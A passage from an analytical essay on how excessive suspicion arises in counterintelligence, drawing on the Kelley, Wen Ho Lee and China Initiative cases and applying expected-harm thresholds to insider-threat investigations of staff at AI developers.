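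The years of suspicion seriously harmed Kelley and his family. Hanssen, the actual spy, resumed spying for the Russians in 1999, while the FBI was investigating Kelley. The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the case in 2003 and criticised the FBI for concentrating on the CIA when it had good reasons to look at its own staff too. The inspector general also rejected the idea that Hanssen was a master spy. The FBI had never given him a polygraph test in 25 years, and it hadn't followed up a 1990 warning from his brother-in-law, another FBI agent, about unexplained cash.

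The investigators deserve credit for being right that a spy existed and for continuing to look for direct evidence. Kelley did have the right access, and some of the coincidences were remarkable, such as Hanssen's use of the same park. The investigators didn't charge Kelley on the basis of a map, and the file they bought cleared him. But he had already passed two fair tests of his innocence, the polygraph and the visitor at the door, and the results hardly lowered their suspicion.

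### Wen Ho Lee at Los Alamos

In 1995 a source gave the CIA a Chinese document that contained secret details of the W-88, an advanced American nuclear warhead. Energy Department officials thought the details had probably leaked from Los Alamos and soon focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American who worked on weapons codes there.

Investigators had reasons to look at Lee. In 1982 he had telephoned a scientist under investigation for espionage and at first denied making the call. He had also travelled to China and failed to report a meeting there with a senior weapons scientist. None of this connected him with the W-88, and people at other laboratories, military offices and contractors also knew the details in the document. Robert Vrooman, who had run counterintelligence at Los Alamos, later said that Lee's ethnicity had been a major reason for singling him out.

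The laboratory dismissed Lee in March 1999, two days after The New York Times reported on the suspected theft. Investigators found the most serious evidence against him only after his dismissal. He had moved large quantities of secret weapons codes to an unsecured computer and copied them onto portable tapes. Several of the tapes have never been found, and Lee said he had thrown them away.

In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Wen Ho Lee on 59 counts of mishandling secret information, 39 of which carried a possible life sentence. None accused him of giving anything to China. He spent 278 days in jail, in solitary confinement, because prosecutors said he was too dangerous to release. Their case for detaining him weakened in August 2000, when an FBI agent admitted giving the court wrong testimony about Lee's alleged dishonesty. The following month Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully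 keeping national defence information, and the government dropped the other 58. Judge James Parker apologised to him for the conditions of his detention and said that the officials responsible had "embarrassed our entire nation and each of us who is a citizen of it".

The plea helps to defend the investigators, since Lee had committed a felony and no laboratory could ignore missing tapes like those. If prosecutors had charged him with that and let him await trial at home, few people would remember the case as an injustice. But they treated a man who had broken the rules for handling secrets as if he were the W-88 spy they had been looking for since 1995. They still don't know who that spy was, or whether there was a single spy at all.

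In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid Lee about $1.6 million to settle his claim that officials had leaked private information about him. By then, Asian American academic groups had called on scientists to boycott the weapons laboratories. The number of applicants the laboratories lost is hard to estimate, but they depended heavily on foreign-born scientists and could lose very few without harm.

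### The China Initiative, 2018 to 2022

The Justice Department began its China Initiative in November 2018 to combat economic espionage by China. The threat was real. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology. In 2022 the FBI's director said the bureau was opening a new China-related case about every 12 hours.

Many of the professors the department charged, though, were accused over what they had told universities and grant agencies about their links with Chinese institutions, not of stealing anything. Hiding a second salary may be fraud, and prosecutors argued that hidden ties were often the first sign of something worse. But an omission on a form can also be a mistake, and some forms were unclear about what they required.

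The outcomes varied. In December 2021, a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of tax offences and of lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme. The trial of Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee ended in a mistrial, and a judge later acquitted him. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT a year after his indictment, having learned that the Energy Department hadn't required him to disclose the ties in question.

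MIT Technology Review compiled a database of the initiative's cases in 2021, because the department had never published a full list. It found 77 cases and about 150 defendants, nearly 90 per cent of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge of economic espionage, which the initiative was supposed to target. This is more telling than the conviction rate or the share of Chinese defendants. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, but that figure makes the initiative look worse than it was, since many of the others were abroad and beyond the reach of American courts, or still awaiting trial. The share of Chinese defendants does not prove bias, because the programme was aimed at one country's espionage.

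The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said his review had found no sign of bias and that genuine security concerns had driven the cases. But he accepted that grouping them under one name had helped create the impression that the department treated people with links to China differently. Prosecutors could still bring such cases without the label.

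Yu Xie and colleagues tried to measure the effect on scientists in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), published in the journal PNAS. They surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent didn't feel safe as researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to do research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. People who were frightened or angry may have been more likely to answer, and those who had thought about leaving may not have planned to do so.

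The same paper also tracked where scientists worked, using the affiliations on more than 200 million papers. It found a steady rise in the number of Chinese-origin scientists moving from the United States back to China. The initiative can't be responsible for all of that rise, which began before 2018, and Chinese universities were offering better jobs over the same period. The evidence that scientists were afraid, which comes from the survey, is therefore stronger than the evidence that fear made them leave. Still, if the prosecutions caused even a small part of the increase, a programme meant to keep American know-how out of China sent some of it there. Lieber, who isn't Chinese, also took a post in Shenzhen in 2025.

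### What a private company can and can't do

An AI developer can search its own systems, question an employee, cut off her access and dismiss her, but it can't detain her. This limits the harm a mistaken suspicion can do, unless the company reports the suspicion to the FBI, because the state can detain her. The OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan spent more than six weeks in custody in 2026 before a judge agreed to release him, and he hasn't been tried.

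Staff at AI developers can also move to a competitor. Oppenheimer could not work on nuclear weapons elsewhere once the commission had refused him clearance, and an officer the CIA distrusted couldn't take his experience to a competing American agency. A researcher whom one AI developer suspects can be working for another within days, at least in California, whether or not she is a spy. False suspicion therefore does less damage to her and more to her employer, because she takes what she knows to a rival, and friends on her old team may follow.

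Lee and Hu both had lawyers who could question the FBI's agents under oath, and in both cases the questioning exposed serious faults. Nosenko and Kelley had no such protection, and their ordeals lasted for years. An employee under suspicion at a private company is closer to Kelley's position. Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, so no judge sees the evidence unless the employee sues, and she may not know enough about it to decide whether a lawsuit is worth the money. A company can provide some of this protection itself by having someone outside the security team read the evidence, hear her answer and decide whether the suspicion still makes sense before she loses her job.

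## How suspicion becomes excessive, and whether AI developers show it

Anyone who reviews a suspicion has to decide how strong it must be before the company acts. Suspicion is excessive when it leads to action that does more expected harm than it prevents, given the evidence at the time. By this definition, an investigator who privately doubts a colleague but takes no action against her isn't being excessive, and neither is one who acts on good evidence against somebody who turns out to be innocent.

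### How sure a company needs to be

Let C be the harm from dismissing an innocent engineer, both to her and to the company through lost work, and let L be the harm from leaving a spy in place. If p is the probability that she is a spy, the expected harm is (1 − p) × C from dismissing her and p × L from keeping her. Dismissal is better than doing nothing only if p is greater than C / (C + L).

If C is $500,000 and L is $10 million, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. An engineer flagged by the screening check described earlier is only 1.6 per cent likely to be a spy. Dismissing her would be excessive, because it would cause an expected $492,000 of harm to prevent an expected $160,000. A discreet review of her file transfers might cost only $50,000 if she is innocent. L is then 200 times C, the threshold falls to 0.5 per cent, and the review is justified. If the review caught only half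 of real spies, the threshold would be about 1 per cent, and the review would still be justified.

A review does little harm only if it is quick and quiet. Jane Ying Wu, a neuroscientist at Northwestern University, came under federal investigation in 2019 and was never charged. Critics say the China Initiative contributed to her suicide in 2024, according to WPXI's *Asian American women feel the impact of Nvidia CEO affair scandal*. Nobody can measure how much the investigation contributed, but a company that counts only its investigators' hours will set C too low.

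Taken literally, the rule would let a company dismiss people who are 95 per cent likely to be innocent, because it compares dismissal only with doing nothing. The company could instead review the case first. If the review catches nine spies in ten and always clears the innocent, dismissing the engineer without a review makes sense only if she is more than 31 per cent likely to be a spy.

The rule also breaks down if L has no limit. Someone might argue that no cost is too high to stop a spy, because a single one could hand a hostile state the most powerful technology in history. The threshold then falls to zero, and the rule requires dismissing everyone. A large enough finite L has the same result. At the 5,000-person company in the earlier example, even an employee cleared by the check has a 1 in 4,700 chance of being a spy, so the rule requires dismissing everyone once L exceeds about $2.4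 billion.

L should include only the loss that dismissing the engineer would prevent. Counting the whole value of the technology overstates L, because a state that loses one source can still hack the servers or recruit someone else. The stakes also raise C. If a lead in AI is worth trillions of dollars, the researchers who maintain it are worth a great deal too, and dismissing hundreds of them would lose that lead.

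### Blame, concealment and secrecy

Mistakes affect a security officer differently from his employer. Everyone at the company may hear about it if he misses a spy, but if he has an innocent engineer dismissed, he will probably never learn that she was innocent, because she looks to him just like a spy he has stopped. Suppose he gives the harm of a wrongful dismissal only a tenth of its full weight. His threshold for dismissal then falls from 4.8 per cent to 0.5, and he dismisses the engineer at 1.6 per cent. Managers who work beside the suspect often have the opposite incentive, since confronting a colleague is unpleasant, and this helps spies like Aldrich Ames stay in their jobs for years.

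Investigators can also treat a lack of evidence as a sign that a suspect is good at hiding it. Suppose they think an engineer is 10 per cent likely to be a spy, and they search her files using a method that finds evidence against 60 per cent of spies and no innocent staff. If they find nothing, the probability should fall to 4.3 per cent, which is below the threshold for dismissal. An investigator who concludes that she must be very careful will keep his estimate at 10 per cent or raise it. Keeping it at 10 per cent makes sense only if the search could never have caught her, which would have made it pointless.

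Investigators should raise their estimate that someone is a spy only if a spy is more likely than an innocent person to produce the result they found. A wiped log, for example, is suspicious because honest engineers rarely wipe their logs. But investigators should decide what would count against a suspect before they look. Those who mistook Brian Kelley's honesty for a spy's discipline evidently hadn't done so.

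Secrecy prevents other people from correcting mistakes like these. An engineer's file might record an unexplained payment of $80,000 from Shanghai. Her manager knows her mother has just sold a flat there, but he isn't allowed to know that the file exists. Investigators may need a week or two of secrecy so she can't delete evidence. After that, the secrecy mostly keeps others from challenging their theory, and they have little reason to end it themselves.

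### Proxies, quarrels and old rules

Finding out what an employee has done takes work, but her nationality is already in the personnel records, which makes group identity a tempting proxy for conduct. Using this proxy can produce results that seem to justify it. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 employees, 2 per cent have broken the same rule about copying files. If investigators examine 500 people from the first group and 50 from the second, they will find about ten offenders in the first and one in the second. The difference comes from how many people they examined, but somebody may cite it as a reason to watch the first group more closely.

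People can also use security accusations to win ordinary disputes at work. Two team leaders might want the same block of chips, and one tells the security team that the other phones her brother in Shenzhen every week. This is true, so the team has to investigate. She can't attend planning meetings during the six-week review, and he gets the chips before it clears her. He may sincerely believe that he did his duty. The company could prevent him from gaining this advantage by delaying the decision about the chips until the review ends. A dispute over policy is harder to postpone, as when officials held Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb against him.

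Companies add security measures after an incident and seldom remove them. Whoever removes a check will be blamed if something goes wrong, but will get no thanks for saving staff a few minutes a week. If a company adds three checks a year, and each wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent staff annually, the checks will flag about 3 per cent of them in the first year. After ten years, the company's 30 checks will flag about 26 per cent a year, assuming their errors are independent.

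Excessive suspicion can also lead an organisation to neglect real threats. Staff who have watched 250 colleagues go through pointless investigations will take the next one less seriously, even if it concerns a real spy. This may have happened at the CIA after Angleton, though the memory of him explains only part of the delay in catching Ames. When a spy missed in this way is discovered, managers are likely to bring back the old measures and add new ones.

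### What gets worse with time

Several of these problems get worse the longer a programme runs. Each year that no spy is found, someone who believes in hidden spies has to explain away another result, and by the tenth year he has staked his reputation on the theory. Files remain after the people who knew why they were opened have retired. Lopsided statistics about one group accumulate. Rules accumulate too, and once there are many of them, nearly everyone has broken one, so it is easier to find something to accuse a person of.

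Blame gives officers a lopsided incentive from the first day, although the incentive becomes stronger after a famous failure. Quarrels depend more on how much there is to fight over than on the programme's age. Laxity, as a reaction, comes and goes.

AI developers have had little time to develop the problems that build up slowly. Angleton ran CIA counterintelligence for 20 years, whereas OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI's stricter rules on access to projects became public only in 2025. High staff turnover may help, because an investigator's favourite theory is less likely to persist after he leaves, but it also leaves fewer people who remember why a rule was introduced.

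### Jacob Coxon's 90 per cent

The best-known recent claim about spies at AI developers comes from Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Shortly afterwards, he said on a podcast that China already had spies at both companies. Asked how sure he was, he said 90 per cent. UDN's *Anthropic前研究員警告* notes that he offered no evidence. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible, according to Antena 3.

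Coxon was more careful than the headlines suggest. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026) reports that he accused nobody by name, rejected stereotypes about Chinese people and said he didn't want a witch hunt. When the interviewer mentioned Mark Chen, an Asian American executive at OpenAI, Coxon said he didn't think Chen was a spy. He expected a ban on Chinese citizens at these companies and found the prospect a little sad, because they were his friends.

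Coxon's estimate isn't outlandish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that he assumed foreign spies had already obtained some sensitive information from AI companies, as Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* reports. But they could have got it by hacking rather than through employees. Coxon's reasons seem weak. He said that staff talk about spies, sometimes as a joke, and admitted he was no expert on security procedures. He also said that the companies don't run background checks, whereas Anthropic says it vets its staff strictly. He may have meant that they don't run the kind a defence contractor would.

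Even if Coxon is right, his figure justifies very little suspicion of any one person. In a company of 5,000 people, a 90 per cent chance of at least one spy means a chance of about 1 in 2,200 for each employee, if the chances are equal and independent. That is roughly a tenth of the threshold for even the $50,000 review. If every possible spy were among 1,000 Chinese employees, the chance for each of them would be 0.23 per cent, still less than half the threshold.

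The figure does support measures that work against any spy, such as limits on copying. Better checks on everyone joining a sensitive team could also make sense. According to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, Coxon wants mandatory background checks and possibly hiring restrictions like those in aerospace. His figure supports the checks much more than the restrictions.

Triolo has a point about the audience, though, because a listener who hears "90 per cent" and "Chinese spies" may well apply the number to the Chinese engineer she knows. The reporting made this easier. Antena 3 opened its story by saying that almost 40 per cent of employees at American AI laboratories were Chinese, but the 38 per cent figure it then cited from MacroPolo covers top AI specialists working in the United States.

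### Suspicion from outside the companies

Much of the public suspicion is about who works at AI developers rather than what anyone there has done. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, has called weak federal oversight and foreign nationals at AI companies a national security threat. Mint's *AI national security threat*, which reports her remarks, adds that a former Google engineer was convicted of stealing secrets to benefit China. A judge had already thrown out the espionage convictions of that engineer, Linwei Ding, in August. Splice Today's *America's AI boom comes with a national security question* counts seven people from China among the first eleven hires at Meta's Superintelligence Labs. The article says it isn't calling every Chinese-born engineer a spy, but the number of Chinese hires isn't evidence of how many spies there are.

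The suspicion can reach people with no connection to any case. Alice Huang used to be an executive at a company that buys Nvidia's chips. In late October 2026, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered her a Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how her relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, became a national scandal. China has called the allegation unsubstantiated. According to WPXI, the Justice Department hasn't found enough evidence that she was a spy.

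Asian American women in technology have since described getting odd looks at work. April Moh, a board member of the civil rights group Stand with Asian Americans, told the Associated Press that colleagues question some women about laptop security when they visit China, and that someone had jokingly asked one woman whether she was a spy. Asking about laptops is sensible if the company asks everyone who travels there. A few anecdotes from an advocate can't show how common the problem is, but the women have nothing in common with the accused except their ancestry and sex.

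Chinese researchers in the US may have more to fear from the government than from their employers. *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026) quotes Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, who said in June that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". Fisher was talking mainly about academics, and noted that most of the investigations hadn't yet led to charges. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (The Star, 2025) describes researchers who have trouble getting visas and are wary of leaving the country in case officials won't let them back in.

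### Suspicion inside the companies

There is less evidence about developers themselves. In 2025, City AM reported growing concern about xenophobia in large technology companies, especially in high-trust roles, but gave no example. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* treats OpenAI's restrictions that year as a sign of paranoia, but also suggests that the company may have been worried about Meta, which was reportedly offering some OpenAI staff nine-figure bonuses to move. A fingerprint scanner may waste money, but it takes each employee only a second or two and doesn't imply that anyone in particular is under suspicion, so it isn't excessive suspicion in the sense that matters here.

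OpenAI's handling of the bug in its conference room looks more like good practice. A specialist team found the recorder while searching the room for devices, not while investigating Saudi employees. The company then restricted Abdulrahman Alfozan's access in stages and dismissed him on the day of his arrest, according to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026). But OpenAI's public statement went further than it needed to by stating as fact that the company had identified the employee who planted the device. Alfozan has since pleaded not guilty.

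The prosecutors' arguments about Alfozan were more mixed. They wrote that his conduct was criminal whether he wanted to help his own career, a foreign government or both, which rightly put his alleged actions ahead of his motives. But they also cited a former Twitter employee accused of helping Saudi officials, who left the US before anyone could charge him (Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026)). Another Saudi's flight is little evidence that Alfozan would flee, and his lawyer pointed out that he had an interview for US citizenship in November. The lack of an extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia was a better argument, because it would apply to anyone who could settle there.

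As of early December 2026, the press seems not to have reported any case in which a frontier developer dismissed someone for spying and the person later proved innocent. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a company needn't tell a dismissed engineer the real reason, and an engineer who knew it would be unlikely to want to publicise it.

### Lax about systems and suspicious of people

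There is much better evidence of weak security than of excessive suspicion. OpenAI staff warned for years that too many people could see too much of its code. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding tool, through a packaging error, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Weak security doesn't rule out excessive suspicion, because a company can be careless with its systems and still be too suspicious of its staff.

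It may even be likely, because warning staff about spies takes an afternoon, while rebuilding a code repository takes months of engineering time that could have gone into the next model. A company short of time may only warn its staff, and its managers may feel that they have dealt with the problem.

Weak access controls also make suspicion more rational. In the earlier example, leaving a spy in place cost $10 million and the threshold for dismissal was 4.8 per cent. If tighter access limits cut that damage to $1 million, the threshold would rise to 33 per cent, and the company could leave most doubtful cases alone. A company that lets hundreds of people copy its weights can leave far fewer of them alone.

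The public cases fit this only in part. Anthropic made its packaging error while accusing Chinese firms of copying Claude, but the accusations concerned outsiders and rested on technical evidence, so they don't show that it distrusted its staff. The closest case is Leopold Aschenbrenner's at OpenAI. If his account is accurate, the company had poor security, he complained about it, and a lawyer questioned his loyalty. But he also says human resources called his memo racist, which suggests at least part of the company was worried about too much suspicion of China.

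The federal government may be a clearer example. The Trump administration has disbanded a strike force that the Justice and Commerce Departments set up to fight technology theft, according to Prokerala's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation. If Fisher is right, investigators were meanwhile paying more attention to academics with links to China. The Times also found that the threat to AI companies comes from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well, so investigators who looked mostly at Chinese researchers would miss much of it.

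AI developers therefore have a well-documented problem with lax systems, but so far show only scattered signs of excessive suspicion. However, the conditions for excessive suspicion are present. Developers now employ former intelligence officers to watch for insider threats, they investigate in private, and politicians and commentators are pressing them to look harder at foreign staff. They would be sensible to set limits on suspicion now, before anyone's career depends on a theory about a hidden spy.

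### Limits on suspicion

A developer should write down, before it has a suspect, what evidence it needs for each kind of action. An odd pattern in file transfers could be enough for security staff to search existing logs. They might need a specific unexplained act before restricting someone's access, and the company might need good evidence of deliberate wrongdoing before dismissing that person. Nationality or family ties alone would never justify any of these actions. The numbers in the decision rule are too rough to settle a real case, but anyone using the rule has to state how likely they think guilt is and what they expect to prevent.

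An employee who faces serious action should be able to appeal to someone who doesn't report to the head of security. She needs to know the facts against her, even if the company hides how it learned them, and she should stay on full pay until the appeal ends. If she wins, she should get back her old access as well as her job, because a researcher who can't open her team's files will soon leave anyway.

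Independent review should cover the investigators' theory as well as the individual case. Somebody from outside the team could ask the investigators, perhaps every six months, what they expected to find, what they found, and what result would persuade them that there is no spy. If they can't name such a result, the reviewer should close the case. The reviewer should also check that each open case has a deadline and a second person who can take over, so that it doesn't stall because an investigator is away on a course, as the Ames case did.

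Security measures should expire unless someone renews them. A check might lapse after two years unless its owner shows what it has caught and how many innocent people it has flagged. Personal files should expire in the same way, so that an old suspicion with no new evidence doesn't affect an engineer's next promotion. Some checks catch nothing because they deter people, but their owners should have to make that case to renew them.

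This works only if the company counts its false positives. It could record how many people each check flags, how many of those it investigates, how many cases end with no evidence of wrongdoing, and how long the people involved waited for an outcome. Breaking the figures down by nationality would show whether any group is flagged or investigated disproportionately. A few of the people cleared may be spies, which would make the count too high, but the error will be small if spies are as rare as in the examples above.

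The company also needs to know how many spies its checks would miss. It could ask a few trusted employees to copy marked but harmless files without permission, to see whether anybody notices. The board should receive the miss rate and the number of false alarms every quarter, and judge the head of security on both. Having to explain 250 false alarms as well as one missed spy would give the head of security a reason to care about a flagged engineer who has a 1.6 per cent chance of being a spy.
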